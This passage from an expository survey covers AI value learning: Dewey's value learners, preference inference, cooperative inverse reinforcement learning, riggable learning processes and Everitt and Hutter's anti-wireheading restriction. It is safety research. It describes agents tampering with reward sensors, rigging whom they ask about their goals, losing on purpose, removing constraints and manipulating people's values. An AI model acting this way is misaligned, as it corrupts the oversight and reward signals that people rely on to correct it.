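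To define a diamond maximiser, the designer picks any theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning. A possible history with diamonds in it counts as real if the world runs the computation that simulates this history under the chosen theory. The theory needn't be fundamental, though Kosoy and Appel don't yet know how to handle one that involves chance. A detailed enough computer simulation of a diamond also seems to count as diamond under this definition, which is a problem if the designer wants physical diamonds.

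A more serious difficulty is what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. The bridge transform can show that the world runs a computation but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the physics might reveal more computations. The agent's goal therefore can't treat an additional computation as bad. For a selfish agent, death must be the worst possible outcome, and for an unselfish one, nothing can be worse than the destruction of everything that matters. Most people can imagine a world so full of suffering that an empty one would be better, but this agent could not prefer the empty world. Reviewing *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection and reported little progress on the theory's open problems.

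## Agents that are uncertain about their utility function

For the agents described so far, the designer has to fix the goal in advance, in terms of percepts, hidden states or computations. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed instead giving the agent a set of possible utility functions and a rule for judging from experience which of them is right.

### From rewards to a value learner

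Dewey first objects to agents that maximise reward. People reward such an agent to get something else done, such as winning chess games, but the agent maximises only the reward and wins games only while that is the best way to get it. If it were rewarded for losing instead, it would try to lose, and if it could control whoever gives the rewards, it would have a reason to do so. Designers can try to block each way of getting reward without doing the intended task, but they are competing with an agent that may be far more capable than they are.

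Dewey's first alternative, the observation-utility maximiser, scores every possible future with a fixed utility function over histories. It gains nothing by taking control of a rewarder unless the function values that. Dewey shows that any computable agent can be written in this form, so the form alone rules out no behaviour.

The value learner replaces the single function with a pool of candidates. If the agent plans up to a fixed last step, the value of a policy $\pi$ is

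$$V^{\pi}=\sum_{h}\xi^{\pi}(h)\sum_{u}P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

Here $h$ runs over the complete histories that might result, and $\xi^{\pi}(h)$ is the probability the agent assigns to each. The inner sum averages the candidates' scores for that history, weighted by $P(u\mid h)$. This is the probability that $u$ is the right utility function given everything in $h$, including evidence the agent has yet to see.

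### Paying to find out

The LessWrong post *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The drone has two candidate utility functions, one for delivery to the owner's home and one for delivery to the owner's workplace. For a small penalty, it can find out where the owner is.

Suppose delivery is worth 1 to the right place and 0 to the wrong place, and that looking always reveals the right place but subtracts 0.05.

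| Probability of "home" | Go home without looking | Look first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The drone looks as long as the less probable candidate has a probability above 0.05.

The drone won't give up expected utility to get evidence that can't change its decision. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that "home" is right, and a blurred picture shows the correct place 80 per cent of the time. If the picture points to the workplace, the probability of "home" falls to 69 per cent, so the drone still goes home. The picture therefore has no value to the drone, whereas a KL agent would value it at about 0.1 bits.

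London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a related theorem for agents that are unsure about the nature and scope of their own values. Under broad conditions, pausing to refine those values has strictly positive expected utility. Some condition is necessary, because the blurred picture doesn't help the drone even if the drone gives up nothing to get it.

The drone looks only because it scores each future with the probabilities it would have in that future. If it used its present probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, delivery to either place would be worth 0.5 whatever it had seen, and looking would only lower the score by 0.05.

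This may seem to conflict with the result of Everitt and colleagues that a realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function and resists any change to it. But the drone's overall goal never changes. As *Value learners and wireheading* points out, the pool and the learning rule together amount to a single fixed utility function over histories:

$$\bar u(h)=\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

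This function assigns 0.5 to going home without looking and 0.95 to going home after seeing the owner there. The agent therefore has no reason to stop learning, but it may have a reason to influence what it learns.

The main concern in the post is that value learners are computationally unrealistic and hard to approximate. If the agent looks only $N$ steps ahead, its next self will care about one step further into the future than its present self does. The present agent would rather be replaced by one that looks $N-1$ steps ahead, then $N-2$, and so on. The discussion under the post compares the agent to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due after that. To get the most out of the plan, the hedonist also has to keep later selves from worrying about the debt.

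### What makes an observation evidence about values?

Dewey's formula requires the designer to specify both the pool of candidate utility functions and the rule $P(u\mid h)$ for assigning them probabilities. A very large pool, such as all computable utility functions, might suffice, but the rule is harder to specify. Percepts can be evidence for or against a candidate environment because it predicts them, but a utility function by itself predicts nothing. Seeing the owner at home is evidence for "home" only because the designer has built into the drone the assumption that people want their sandwiches delivered where they are.

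More data can't replace such a rule, as *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves with a short argument. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same records with the same probabilities, but the right action is $a_0$ in one and $a_1$ in the other. Any procedure that sees only the records chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of choosing $a_0$ and $a_1$ add up to at most 1, so in at least one world the procedure is wrong with probability at least 1/2, however long the records are.

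Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is the normal situation when an agent tries to infer what a person wants from what the person does. They model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

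For example, suppose somebody smokes after lunch every day.

| How the person chooses | What the person wants | How to help |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best action | To smoke | Bring cigarettes |
| Gives in to cravings | Not to smoke | Hide the cigarettes |
| Does the same whatever the goal | Nothing | No action is better than any other |
| Always takes the worst action | The opposite of everything the person seems to want | Prevent whatever the person tries to do |

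Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward changes no choice and does no harm. If the person always acts optimally, observing them in enough different environments removes most of the other ambiguities. But if the observer doesn't know how rational the person is, even a record of what the person would do in every situation is consistent with every row of the table. Whatever an agent does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

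### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a prior favouring simple hypotheses, like the universal prior, doesn't help here. Applying a planner to a reward function is a simple operation, so no pair that produces the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But given the behaviour, it takes only a few more bits to write down some absurd pairs:

- a planner that ignores its goal and always produces this behaviour, with a reward of 0 for everything;
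- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does;
- the same pair with both parts reversed, so that the planner seeks the lowest reward and the person's actual choices get −1.

All three are therefore within a few bits of the simplest possible explanation. Reversing the correct pair also works, and gives a pair of nearly the same length with the opposite reward function.

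Suppose a value learner considers only the correct pair and its reversal. If they have equal weight, the two reward functions cancel and the agent is indifferent between all its actions. If the reversed pair is one bit shorter, it has a weight of 2/3, the average reward function is $-R/3$, and the agent does the opposite of what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. The correct pair must include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake.

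These arguments show that the correct pair is complex, but not that a shorter program could generate the behaviour. Human behaviour is very complex, and a description of what people want and how they think might be the shortest program for it. Even then, the correct pair would be shorter than the absurd pairs by at most the few bits it takes to construct them. If an absurd pair needs five extra bits, it starts with 1/32 of the correct pair's weight, and further observation never changes that ratio because both pairs predict exactly the same behaviour.

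Examining how a person reaches a decision might help reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling his bet with a full house. She may want the money and have worked out that her cards will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These opposite goals lead to the same call, but through different algorithms, since one estimates the chance of winning from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. An observer who could read Alice's algorithm could tell which goal she has, but only if they already knew which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob.

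### Adding assumptions about people

People often agree when they infer what someone else wants, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Armstrong's follow-up post, *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice*, proposes extracting them from people and giving them to the agent. The shared assumptions could be applied to everyone, whereas learning one person's values directly doesn't reveal anybody else's. Armstrong also treats the assumptions as part of the definition of human values.

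Economists who estimate preferences from choices have long relied on added assumptions. They commonly assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often, by a known formula. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour then reveals only differences in value. If someone chooses thrillers three times as often as comedies, a thriller is worth $\ln 3\approx 1.1$ more than a comedy on the model's scale, but the comedy might be worth 0 or 100. The choices also don't separate rewards from patience. A student who stays in to study may enjoy studying or may care a great deal about a distant exam. Economists often treat the discount factor as known and fix one reward in each state, which leaves as many unknowns as the data can determine.

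How much an agent can learn about a person's preferences from their choices depends on what it assumes about how the person chooses. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss per choice tends to zero, it can do well by always recommending the kind of film the viewer chose last. But it can't learn how much more the viewer likes that kind than the others, because a viewer who ends up watching only thrillers might like comedies almost as much or not at all. If the observer assumes instead that the viewer settles into noisily rational choices with a known level of noise, it can also learn these differences from how often the viewer chooses each kind.

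People can also be wrong about what they are judging. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest treating the approval as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. Suppose the evaluator values a grasp at $a$ and a quick movement at $b$. If every video looks like a quick grasp, the ratings determine only $a+b$. Adding one video that looks like a slow grasp determines $a$, and therefore $b$. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about the observations cover, in this sense, every combination of features that can occur. The theorem requires a model of those beliefs, and the paper makes only a preliminary proposal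 for getting one from large AI models.

### When the person is trying to be understood

In all these methods, the agent only watches the person act. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats learning as a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over $\theta$ and always aims to maximise the human's reward. If it learns that the human wants coffee, it brings the human coffee but doesn't come to want coffee itself.

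In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so staples are slightly better. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5, estimates it at 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that the two are about equally good and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

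| Human makes | Human's items | Robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 to convey information worth 4.1. In the best solution, the human makes one of each when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. For other values of $\theta$, the human has no reason to depart from the obvious choice, so teaching raises the average total over all values of $\theta$ only from 69 to about 69.3.

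Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a grid where a simulated human steered a robot that then had to act alone. In an expert demonstration, the human went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while in an instructive one the human also visited another good spot. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the instructive demonstrations gave the robot a better estimate of the reward and a smaller loss. The loss was smallest when the robot expected a moderately rational human. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best path.

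Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to the game, because the robot needs to know how the human's choices depend on $\theta$. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what the robot learns from one action depends on the human's entire policy. If the human makes two staples, the robot should infer an average $\theta$ of 1/4 if the human would make one of each only at exactly 0.5, but 1/6 if the human would do so anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. A human who chose against their own preferences would lead the robot to infer the opposite of what they want.

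Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of policies as if the two players could agree on them beforehand, but don't explain how the players would reach that agreement. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve the game and dropped the requirement that the human be rational, though the robot still needs a model of how the human acts. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats coordination as a learning problem in which the two players play many rounds, and measures their success by their joint regret.

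*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lets the human make noisy choices, but at first assumes that both players know how noisy they are and that a single number measures how good each outcome is for the human. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to assumptions like the second. A robot in such a game is uncertain which utility function the human has but assumes that the human has one, as does Dewey's value learner. If somebody has no view on how justice compares with mercy, every utility function in the pool still ranks them, and the agent will act on an average of rankings that the person doesn't hold.

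## Agents that can influence the values they learn

A value learner judges each imagined future by what it would have learned about its goal by then. This gives it a reason to learn, but can also lead it to choose what it learns. Suppose an agent can ask either of two people what its goal should be, and knows what each will say. Person A will endorse an easy goal, from which the agent expects a utility of 1, and person B a hard one, from which it expects only 0.3. If whatever the agent hears becomes its goal, it will ask A because it expects more utility that way.

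Now suppose one of the two goals was already the right one before the agent asked, and the agent treats the answers as evidence about which. An answer it can predict with certainty doesn't change its beliefs, whoever gives it. An answer it can't predict may change them, but the agent can't choose the direction. Say it starts by giving the two goals equal probability, and thinks A is right 80 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent. Asking A moves the probability of the easy goal to 0.8 or 0.2, and asking B moves it to 0.6 or 0.4. Either way the two results are equally likely, so the average is 0.5 whomever it asks. The agent may still prefer to ask A, but only because A is better informed.

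### Motivated value selection

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) used "motivated value selection" to mean an agent's manipulation of the process that determines its values. The main example, "Cake or Death", is named after an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should value only cakes or only deaths, at 1 unit each. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it doesn't ask which value is right, it causes three deaths, for an expected utility of $0.5\cdot 3=1.5$.

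| What the agent expects to hear if it asks | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| "Cake" or "death", with equal probability | 2 | 1.5 |
| "Cake", with certainty | 1 | 1.5 |

An agent that is unsure whether its goal is cake or death will ask if it can't predict the answer. If it knows the answer will be "cake", it doesn't ask, because it would then have to settle for one cake. It continues to give each goal a probability of 0.5, even though it knows what it would hear. If it could instead bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would give up as much as 1.5 units of utility to hear "cake".

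A Bayesian agent can't treat facts this way. If it knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince it of something, it is already convinced. In general, its present probability equals the average of its possible later ones. Armstrong asks for the same property in beliefs about values and calls it conservation of expected ethics:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u\mid h)\,\big|\,a\big]=P(u)\qquad\text{for every utility function } u \text{ and action } a$$

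This isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. If it never asks about values, it makes three of whatever is easy and expects 1.5. If it asks, it will hear that the right goal is the hard one, and it then expects only 1. So it avoids asking, although cake and death each keep an average probability of 0.5. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact $f$ as well:

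$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u\mid h)\,\big|\,f,a\big]=P(u\mid f)$$

If $f$ is "death is the easy option", asking would reduce the probability of the death goal to zero. The agent must therefore give that goal zero probability if death is easy, whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by not asking. Armstrong doesn't know how to build such an agent in general and suspects the condition may be too strong to be useful.

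The paper's other remedy gives up probabilities over goals. The agent maximises $u$ until a signal tells it to maximise $v$, and a correction to its utility then compensates it for the change:

$$U=v-\mathbb{E}[v\mid\text{switch}]+\mathbb{E}[u\mid\text{no switch}]$$

If the agent expects 10 from keeping $u$ and 4 from pursuing $v$, its expected utility after the switch is $4-4+10=10$, so it gains nothing by blocking the signal or provoking it. The designer sends the signal through a random process that has a tiny chance of stopping it, so that the expected utility of keeping $u$ is defined.

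This method requires little advance knowledge of the right values, because the people who send the signal supply them. They must still specify which signals count as legitimate. Because of its indifference, the agent ignores its later goal until the switch. An agent that makes paper today and will protect a forest tomorrow would cut down the whole forest for one extra sheet. The agent also has no reason to keep the signalling equipment working.

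### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues define two properties that a learning process should have. A learning process is a rule $P(u\mid h)$ that gives the probability of each utility function $u$ after a complete history $h$, as in Dewey's formula.

A process is **uninfluenceable** if the right utility function depends only on the environment. Formally, there must be probabilities $P(u\mid\nu)$, one for each utility function in each candidate environment, such that

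$$P(u\mid h)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,P(u\mid\nu)$$

Learning about values is then a form of learning about the world. A process is **unriggable** if, from any history $h$ so far, the average utility function that the agent will end up with is the same for every policy $\pi$:

$$\sum_{h'}P(h'\mid h,\pi)\sum_u P(u\mid h')\,u$$

Here $h'$ runs over the complete histories that continue $h$. The process is riggable if the average depends on $\pi$. Whatever an agent does, its expected later weight for an environment equals its present weight. In an uninfluenceable process, the utility functions depend only on these weights, so every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

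In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the parent's answer is final. The banker's utility function assigns 10 to being a banker, and the doctor's assigns 1 to being a doctor. Whether the child can rig the answer depends on what it believes about its parents.

| The child's beliefs | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | The process is |
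|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

The middle case is influenceable because no single assignment of goals to environments fits what the agent learns from each parent. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the agent hears "banker" from the mother, it becomes certain of the banker goal, and this environment remains possible, so the banker goal must be the right one there. By the same reasoning, hearing "doctor" from the father means the doctor goal must be the right one in that environment.

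Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that gives the same average utility function after every history and so leads to the same optimal behaviour. In the middle case, the uninfluenceable process assigns $\tfrac32 u_B-\tfrac12 u_D$ to the environment where both parents say "banker", and $\tfrac12u_B+\tfrac12u_D$ to those where they disagree. If the mother says "banker", the average over the two remaining environments is exactly $u_B$. But in the first environment a doctor's success counts against the child, which is unlikely to be what anyone intended.

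The forum post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more natural equivalent, in which a ghost possesses whichever parent the child asks and gives its own opinion. The child sees the same answers with the same probabilities, but only the ghost's opinion matters. The post also shows how easily the original process can become riggable. If the child reads in mother's diary that she favours banking, asking her will certainly lead to the banker goal, while asking father will still lead to it half the time, so the child can rig the result. Since the definition covers every history the child might reach, the process was riggable all along if the child could find the diary. In the ghost version, reading the ghost's diary would change the child's expectations about both parents' answers equally.

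Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is that its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two goals, so that it aims for the other side to win. Whether or not it swaps them, "white wins" and "black wins" each have probability 1/2 of being its goal, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's 2015 condition would forbid this because, if the coin makes the agent white, swapping changes the probability that its goal is "white wins" from 1 to 0.

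The converse theorem applies to this agent too, so some uninfluenceable process also makes it lose on purpose. Uninfluenceability guarantees that the goal depends on facts outside the agent's control, but not that these are the right facts. It also doesn't prevent the agent from manipulating people to achieve its goal. For example, an agent certain from the start that its goal is to make people smile can't influence what it learns about that goal, but it may still drug people to make them smile.

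### Choosing what is worse under every goal

An agent with a riggable process may even choose a policy that is worse according to every goal it is considering. Armstrong and colleagues show this with an example on a small grid. Money lies one step north of the agent's starting position, and a stethoscope lies one step south. The agent's father is one step west, and its mother is two steps east. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward under both goals.

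Suppose the agent knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It walks to its mother, hears her answer, walks back and takes the money, for a total of 9.5 by the banker's utility function. Going straight to the money would give 9.9. The detour is also 0.4 worse by the doctor's utility function, which gives nothing for money. The agent makes the detour because the banker goal becomes certain only once its mother has spoken.

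An agent that maximises its expected utility under an unriggable process never sacrifices utility by choosing a policy whose every possible result is worse, under all the candidate utility functions, than the results of another policy. The average of the candidates is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and a policy that is worse under all of them is also worse under their average. A riggable process doesn't always lead to such a sacrifice with the utility functions it has. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for every riggable process, replacing the utility functions with certain others, while keeping the structure of the process, makes the agent sacrifice utility in this way.

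### Using what the agent would have learned

One can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having it depend on a counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a goal written on paper in an envelope. If the agent is instructed to pursue the goal that somebody put there an hour ago, it can't change the goal. If the instruction refers to the goal that will be there in an hour, the agent can write its own. If it refers to the goal that would have been there in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, the agent can still write a note, but the note isn't evidence of what people would have written without the agent.

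In the general version, the designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$ and defines the right goal in each environment as what the agent would have learned by following that policy:

$$P(u\mid\nu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\nu)\,P(u\mid h)$$

The agent doesn't have to follow the default policy $\pi_0$. On the grid, this policy was to walk straight to the mother, so the right goal was whatever she would say. Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent and a counterfactual one by trial and error, 1,000 times for each set of beliefs. The standard agent gave each goal a probability of 1/2 until it had asked a parent. The table gives the average reward of the policies the agents learned, measured by the mother's answer.

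| The agent's beliefs | Standard agent | Reward | Counterfactual agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks father and obeys | 2.45 | Asks mother and obeys | 5.0 |
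| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks father and obeys | 5.2 | Asks father and obeys | 5.2 |

In the second row, the standard agent knows what answer it would hear and avoids hearing it. It values the money at 4.9 because it still gives the banker goal a probability of 1/2. In the third row, it asks its father because he is nearer, even though his answer gives no information about what its mother would say.

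The counterfactual agent had to do at least as well, because the comparison uses the goal built into that agent's design. Someone who trusted the father would have picked another default policy. So the designer must know in advance whose answer should count and under what circumstances, and must have a learning process that would produce a good goal if the agent did not interfere with it. The agent also needs sound beliefs about events that may never happen.

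Armstrong and colleagues add that even "asking a parent" needs a definition of "asking" and of "parent". They also warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for designers who expect to make mistakes, because an uninfluenceable process requires them to settle so much beforehand. Whether a process is riggable or influenceable also depends on the agent's beliefs. A child who wrongly thinks that its parents agree has no reason to prefer asking one over the other, but whom it asks still decides its career.

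### Reward as evidence about a utility function

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) keeps AIXI's reward signal but treats it as evidence about what is valuable. ("Wireheading" means tampering with one's own reward, as the reward maximiser does with the delusion box.) In the paper's model, the agent takes a single action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. Somebody with the true utility function $u^*$ sees the state and sends the reward $u^*(s)$. The agent receives this reward through a sensor. The sensor's condition is part of the state and may alter the reward the agent receives.

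The agent starts with a probability $C(u)$ for each candidate utility function. When it sees a reward $r$ in state $s$, it keeps only the candidates for which $u(s)=r$. After a reward of 1, every remaining candidate gives the state a utility of 1, so the agent's expected utility is also 1. Maximising expected utility is therefore the same as maximising reward, and the agent still has an incentive to tamper with its reward.

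What helps is to compare two predictions. Let $B(r\mid s)$ be the probability that the sensor will show $r$ in state $s$, and let $C(r\mid s)$ be the combined probability of the candidates for which $u(s)=r$. Everitt and Hutter assume that the predictions agree in every state where the sensor is honest. They then restrict the agent to actions that satisfy

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\qquad\text{for every reward } r \text{ and every state } s \text{ that } a \text{ may lead to}$$

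If an action fixes the sensor at 1, $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1. $C$ gives that reward a lower probability unless every candidate utility function gives the resulting state a utility of 1. If the two probabilities differ, the agent is not allowed to take the action.

Now take a permitted action, and let $P(u\mid s,r)$ be the agent's belief in a candidate $u$ after it sees reward $r$ in state $s$. Because the two predictions are equal, this belief averages over the possible rewards to

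$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,P(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,P(u\mid s,r)=C(u)$$

The last step is the averaging rule for Bayesian beliefs. The result is Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, which here follows from the restriction. The value of a permitted action therefore reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$$

The reward no longer appears in this value, so the agent can't raise the value just by changing what the sensor shows. It can still learn from the reward it receives.

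For example, suppose a chess agent can either reach a neutral position, which both of its candidate utility functions value at 0, or lose the game. Candidate $u_1$ has probability 2/3 and values a loss at −1, while $u_2$ has probability 1/3 and values it at 1. Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, which makes $u_2$ appear correct and yields a utility of 1. The restriction rules out this action because fixing the sensor makes a reward of 1 certain, whereas $C$ assigns that reward a probability of only 1/3 after a loss. Losing with an honest sensor is worth $-\tfrac23+\tfrac13=-\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

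The restriction doesn't rule out every false reading. In the neutral position, where both candidates predict 0, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test. Everitt and Hutter's example also permits this sensor after a loss, but their definition rules it out because neither candidate predicts 0 there. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ were equally probable, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would also pass, and the agent would learn the opposite of the truth. Under the theorem, the agent has no reason to choose such a sensor, and Everitt and Hutter assume that it won't end up with one by accident.

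In the simulation, the agent chose among 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor. The reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, the restriction limited the other agent to states with an accurate sensor.

The designer doesn't need to list the ways of tampering or find the sensor in the agent's world model, but someone has to supply probabilities $C(u)$ that match the agent's predictions of reward. Everitt and Hutter suggest inferring these probabilities from a few states in which the sensor is certainly accurate, using equations given by the predicted rewards there. In the simulation, which had ten candidate utility functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. It is an open question how to do this for a large or infinite set of candidates,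 and how much a slight mismatch would matter.

The designer also has to exclude certain candidate utility functions, or at least make them very improbable. One such function values whatever the sensor shows. It fits every reading, accurate or not, so no reward can ever be evidence against it, and an agent that believes in it wants a false reading for its own sake. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it removes only the incentive to change the evidence.

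### When the utility function conflicts with the agent's definition

Everitt and Hutter considered a simpler design that always maximises utility under its current beliefs about $u$. They rejected it because, like an agent whose utility depends on a learned model, it would have a reason to stop learning. Hibbard describes this problem as an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition. The definition includes everything the agent is programmed to do regardless of whether it maximises utility, such as updating its beliefs about values.

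Hibbard regards motivated value selection as one case of this problem. Another is an agent that maximises utility subject to constraints, which will look for ways to remove them. Everitt and Hutter's restriction on actions is such a constraint. Their agent takes only one action, so it has no chance to remove the restriction, but if it took several, a permitted action might disable the restriction on later ones. They leave the extension to several steps for future work.

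The conflict is hard to avoid if the agent is supposed to serve people whose values change. Hibbard wants the agent to keep up with such changes, and asks whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a dilemma for an agent that learns from how well its past actions turned out. If the agent judges actions by people's values as they change, it has an incentive to make people easier to please. If it judges all its actions by the values people hold at one fixed time, it loses that incentive, but its program still has to update that time, and the agent may try to remove the update.

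Hibbard proposes judging each past action by the values people held just before it, and giving the action a value of 0 if it changed people so that they rate the same results more highly. For example, if people would have rated an action's results at 0.5 before it but rate them at 0.7 afterwards, the action gets 0 because the increase comes from the change in the people. The strictest version of the rule allows no such increase at any later time. Two weaker versions require only that the differences don't add up to an increase, either with equal weights or with more weight on later ones.

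The rule can't distinguish corrupting people's values from improving them. Hibbard expects advanced AI to give people better education, and he welcomes the change in values this would bring. But if educated people think more highly of the resulting world than they would have before their education, the strictest version of the rule gives that education a value of 0. It doesn't apply this penalty to actions that make people harder to please.

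To apply the rule, the agent also needs to know how people living at one time would rate the world at another time. Hibbard proposes that it simulate each person exploring a visual model of that world and scoring it between 0 and 1. The designer doesn't have to write down what people value, but must trust the agent's model of each person. The rule penalises only past actions, so the agent has to infer from them which future actions would corrupt people's values. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent will infer this correctly, and suggests estimating the probability that it will.

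## Can the goal be chosen independently of the world model?

Hibbard's rule makes the goal depend heavily on the agent's world model, though one attraction of replacing AIXI's reward was the hope of keeping them separate. Wyeth and Hutter write that people who want AI systems to share human aims may want a "modular and user-specifiable utility function". Wyeth is more cautious in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, writing that AIXI doesn't solve the problem of choosing a utility function that fits human values, but does "modularize" the problem to some extent.

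In its full form, the claim is that a designer can combine any goal with any beliefs and get an agent that pursues that goal. It needs four premises:

1. Any goal can take the form of a utility function over histories.
2. The designer can fix the agent's beliefs without referring to its goal.
3. The same planner works for every goal.
4. The agent's behaviour follows the goal it has.

### A utility function for every agent

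Dewey proves that any computable agent can be written as a utility maximiser. Let $A$ be a deterministic agent that takes action $A(h)$ after history $h$. Define a utility function that is 1 if every action in a history is the one $A$ would have taken, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this function does whatever $A$ does.

Over endless histories Dewey's function isn't continuous, because one late departure from $A$ lowers the utility from 1 to 0. A small change makes it fit Wyeth and Hutter's definition:

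$$u(h)=1-\sum_{k\,:\,a_k\neq A(h_{<k})}2^{-k}$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the history before step $k$. A departure at step 10 now costs only 1/1024, and copying $A$ is still optimal.

The construction reproduces only behaviour, and the premise requires more than that. For example, a function of this kind can reproduce the choices of the agent with a large penalty on variance, but not its preferences, because they violate the independence axiom. The construction also doesn't extend to agents that randomise, such as Inq. The expected utility of tossing a coin between two actions is the average of their expected utilities, so a random choice can tie for best but can't be the only best choice.

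The result holds for deterministic agents, but it explains very little. To find the best action, the maximiser has to run $A$ and then give $A$'s choice the highest score, so the scoring adds nothing to running $A$.

Suppose a controller turns on the heating whenever its thermometer reads below 20 degrees. We could say that its goal is to follow this rule, or that its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees or more. If the second description were true, a controller that learned that its thermometer read five degrees too high would turn on the heating at a reading of 24. An ordinary controller wouldn't, so that description is false. No behaviour could contradict the first description, because we write it only after finding out what the controller does. Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's goal relies partly on goals written to fit behaviour in this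 way.

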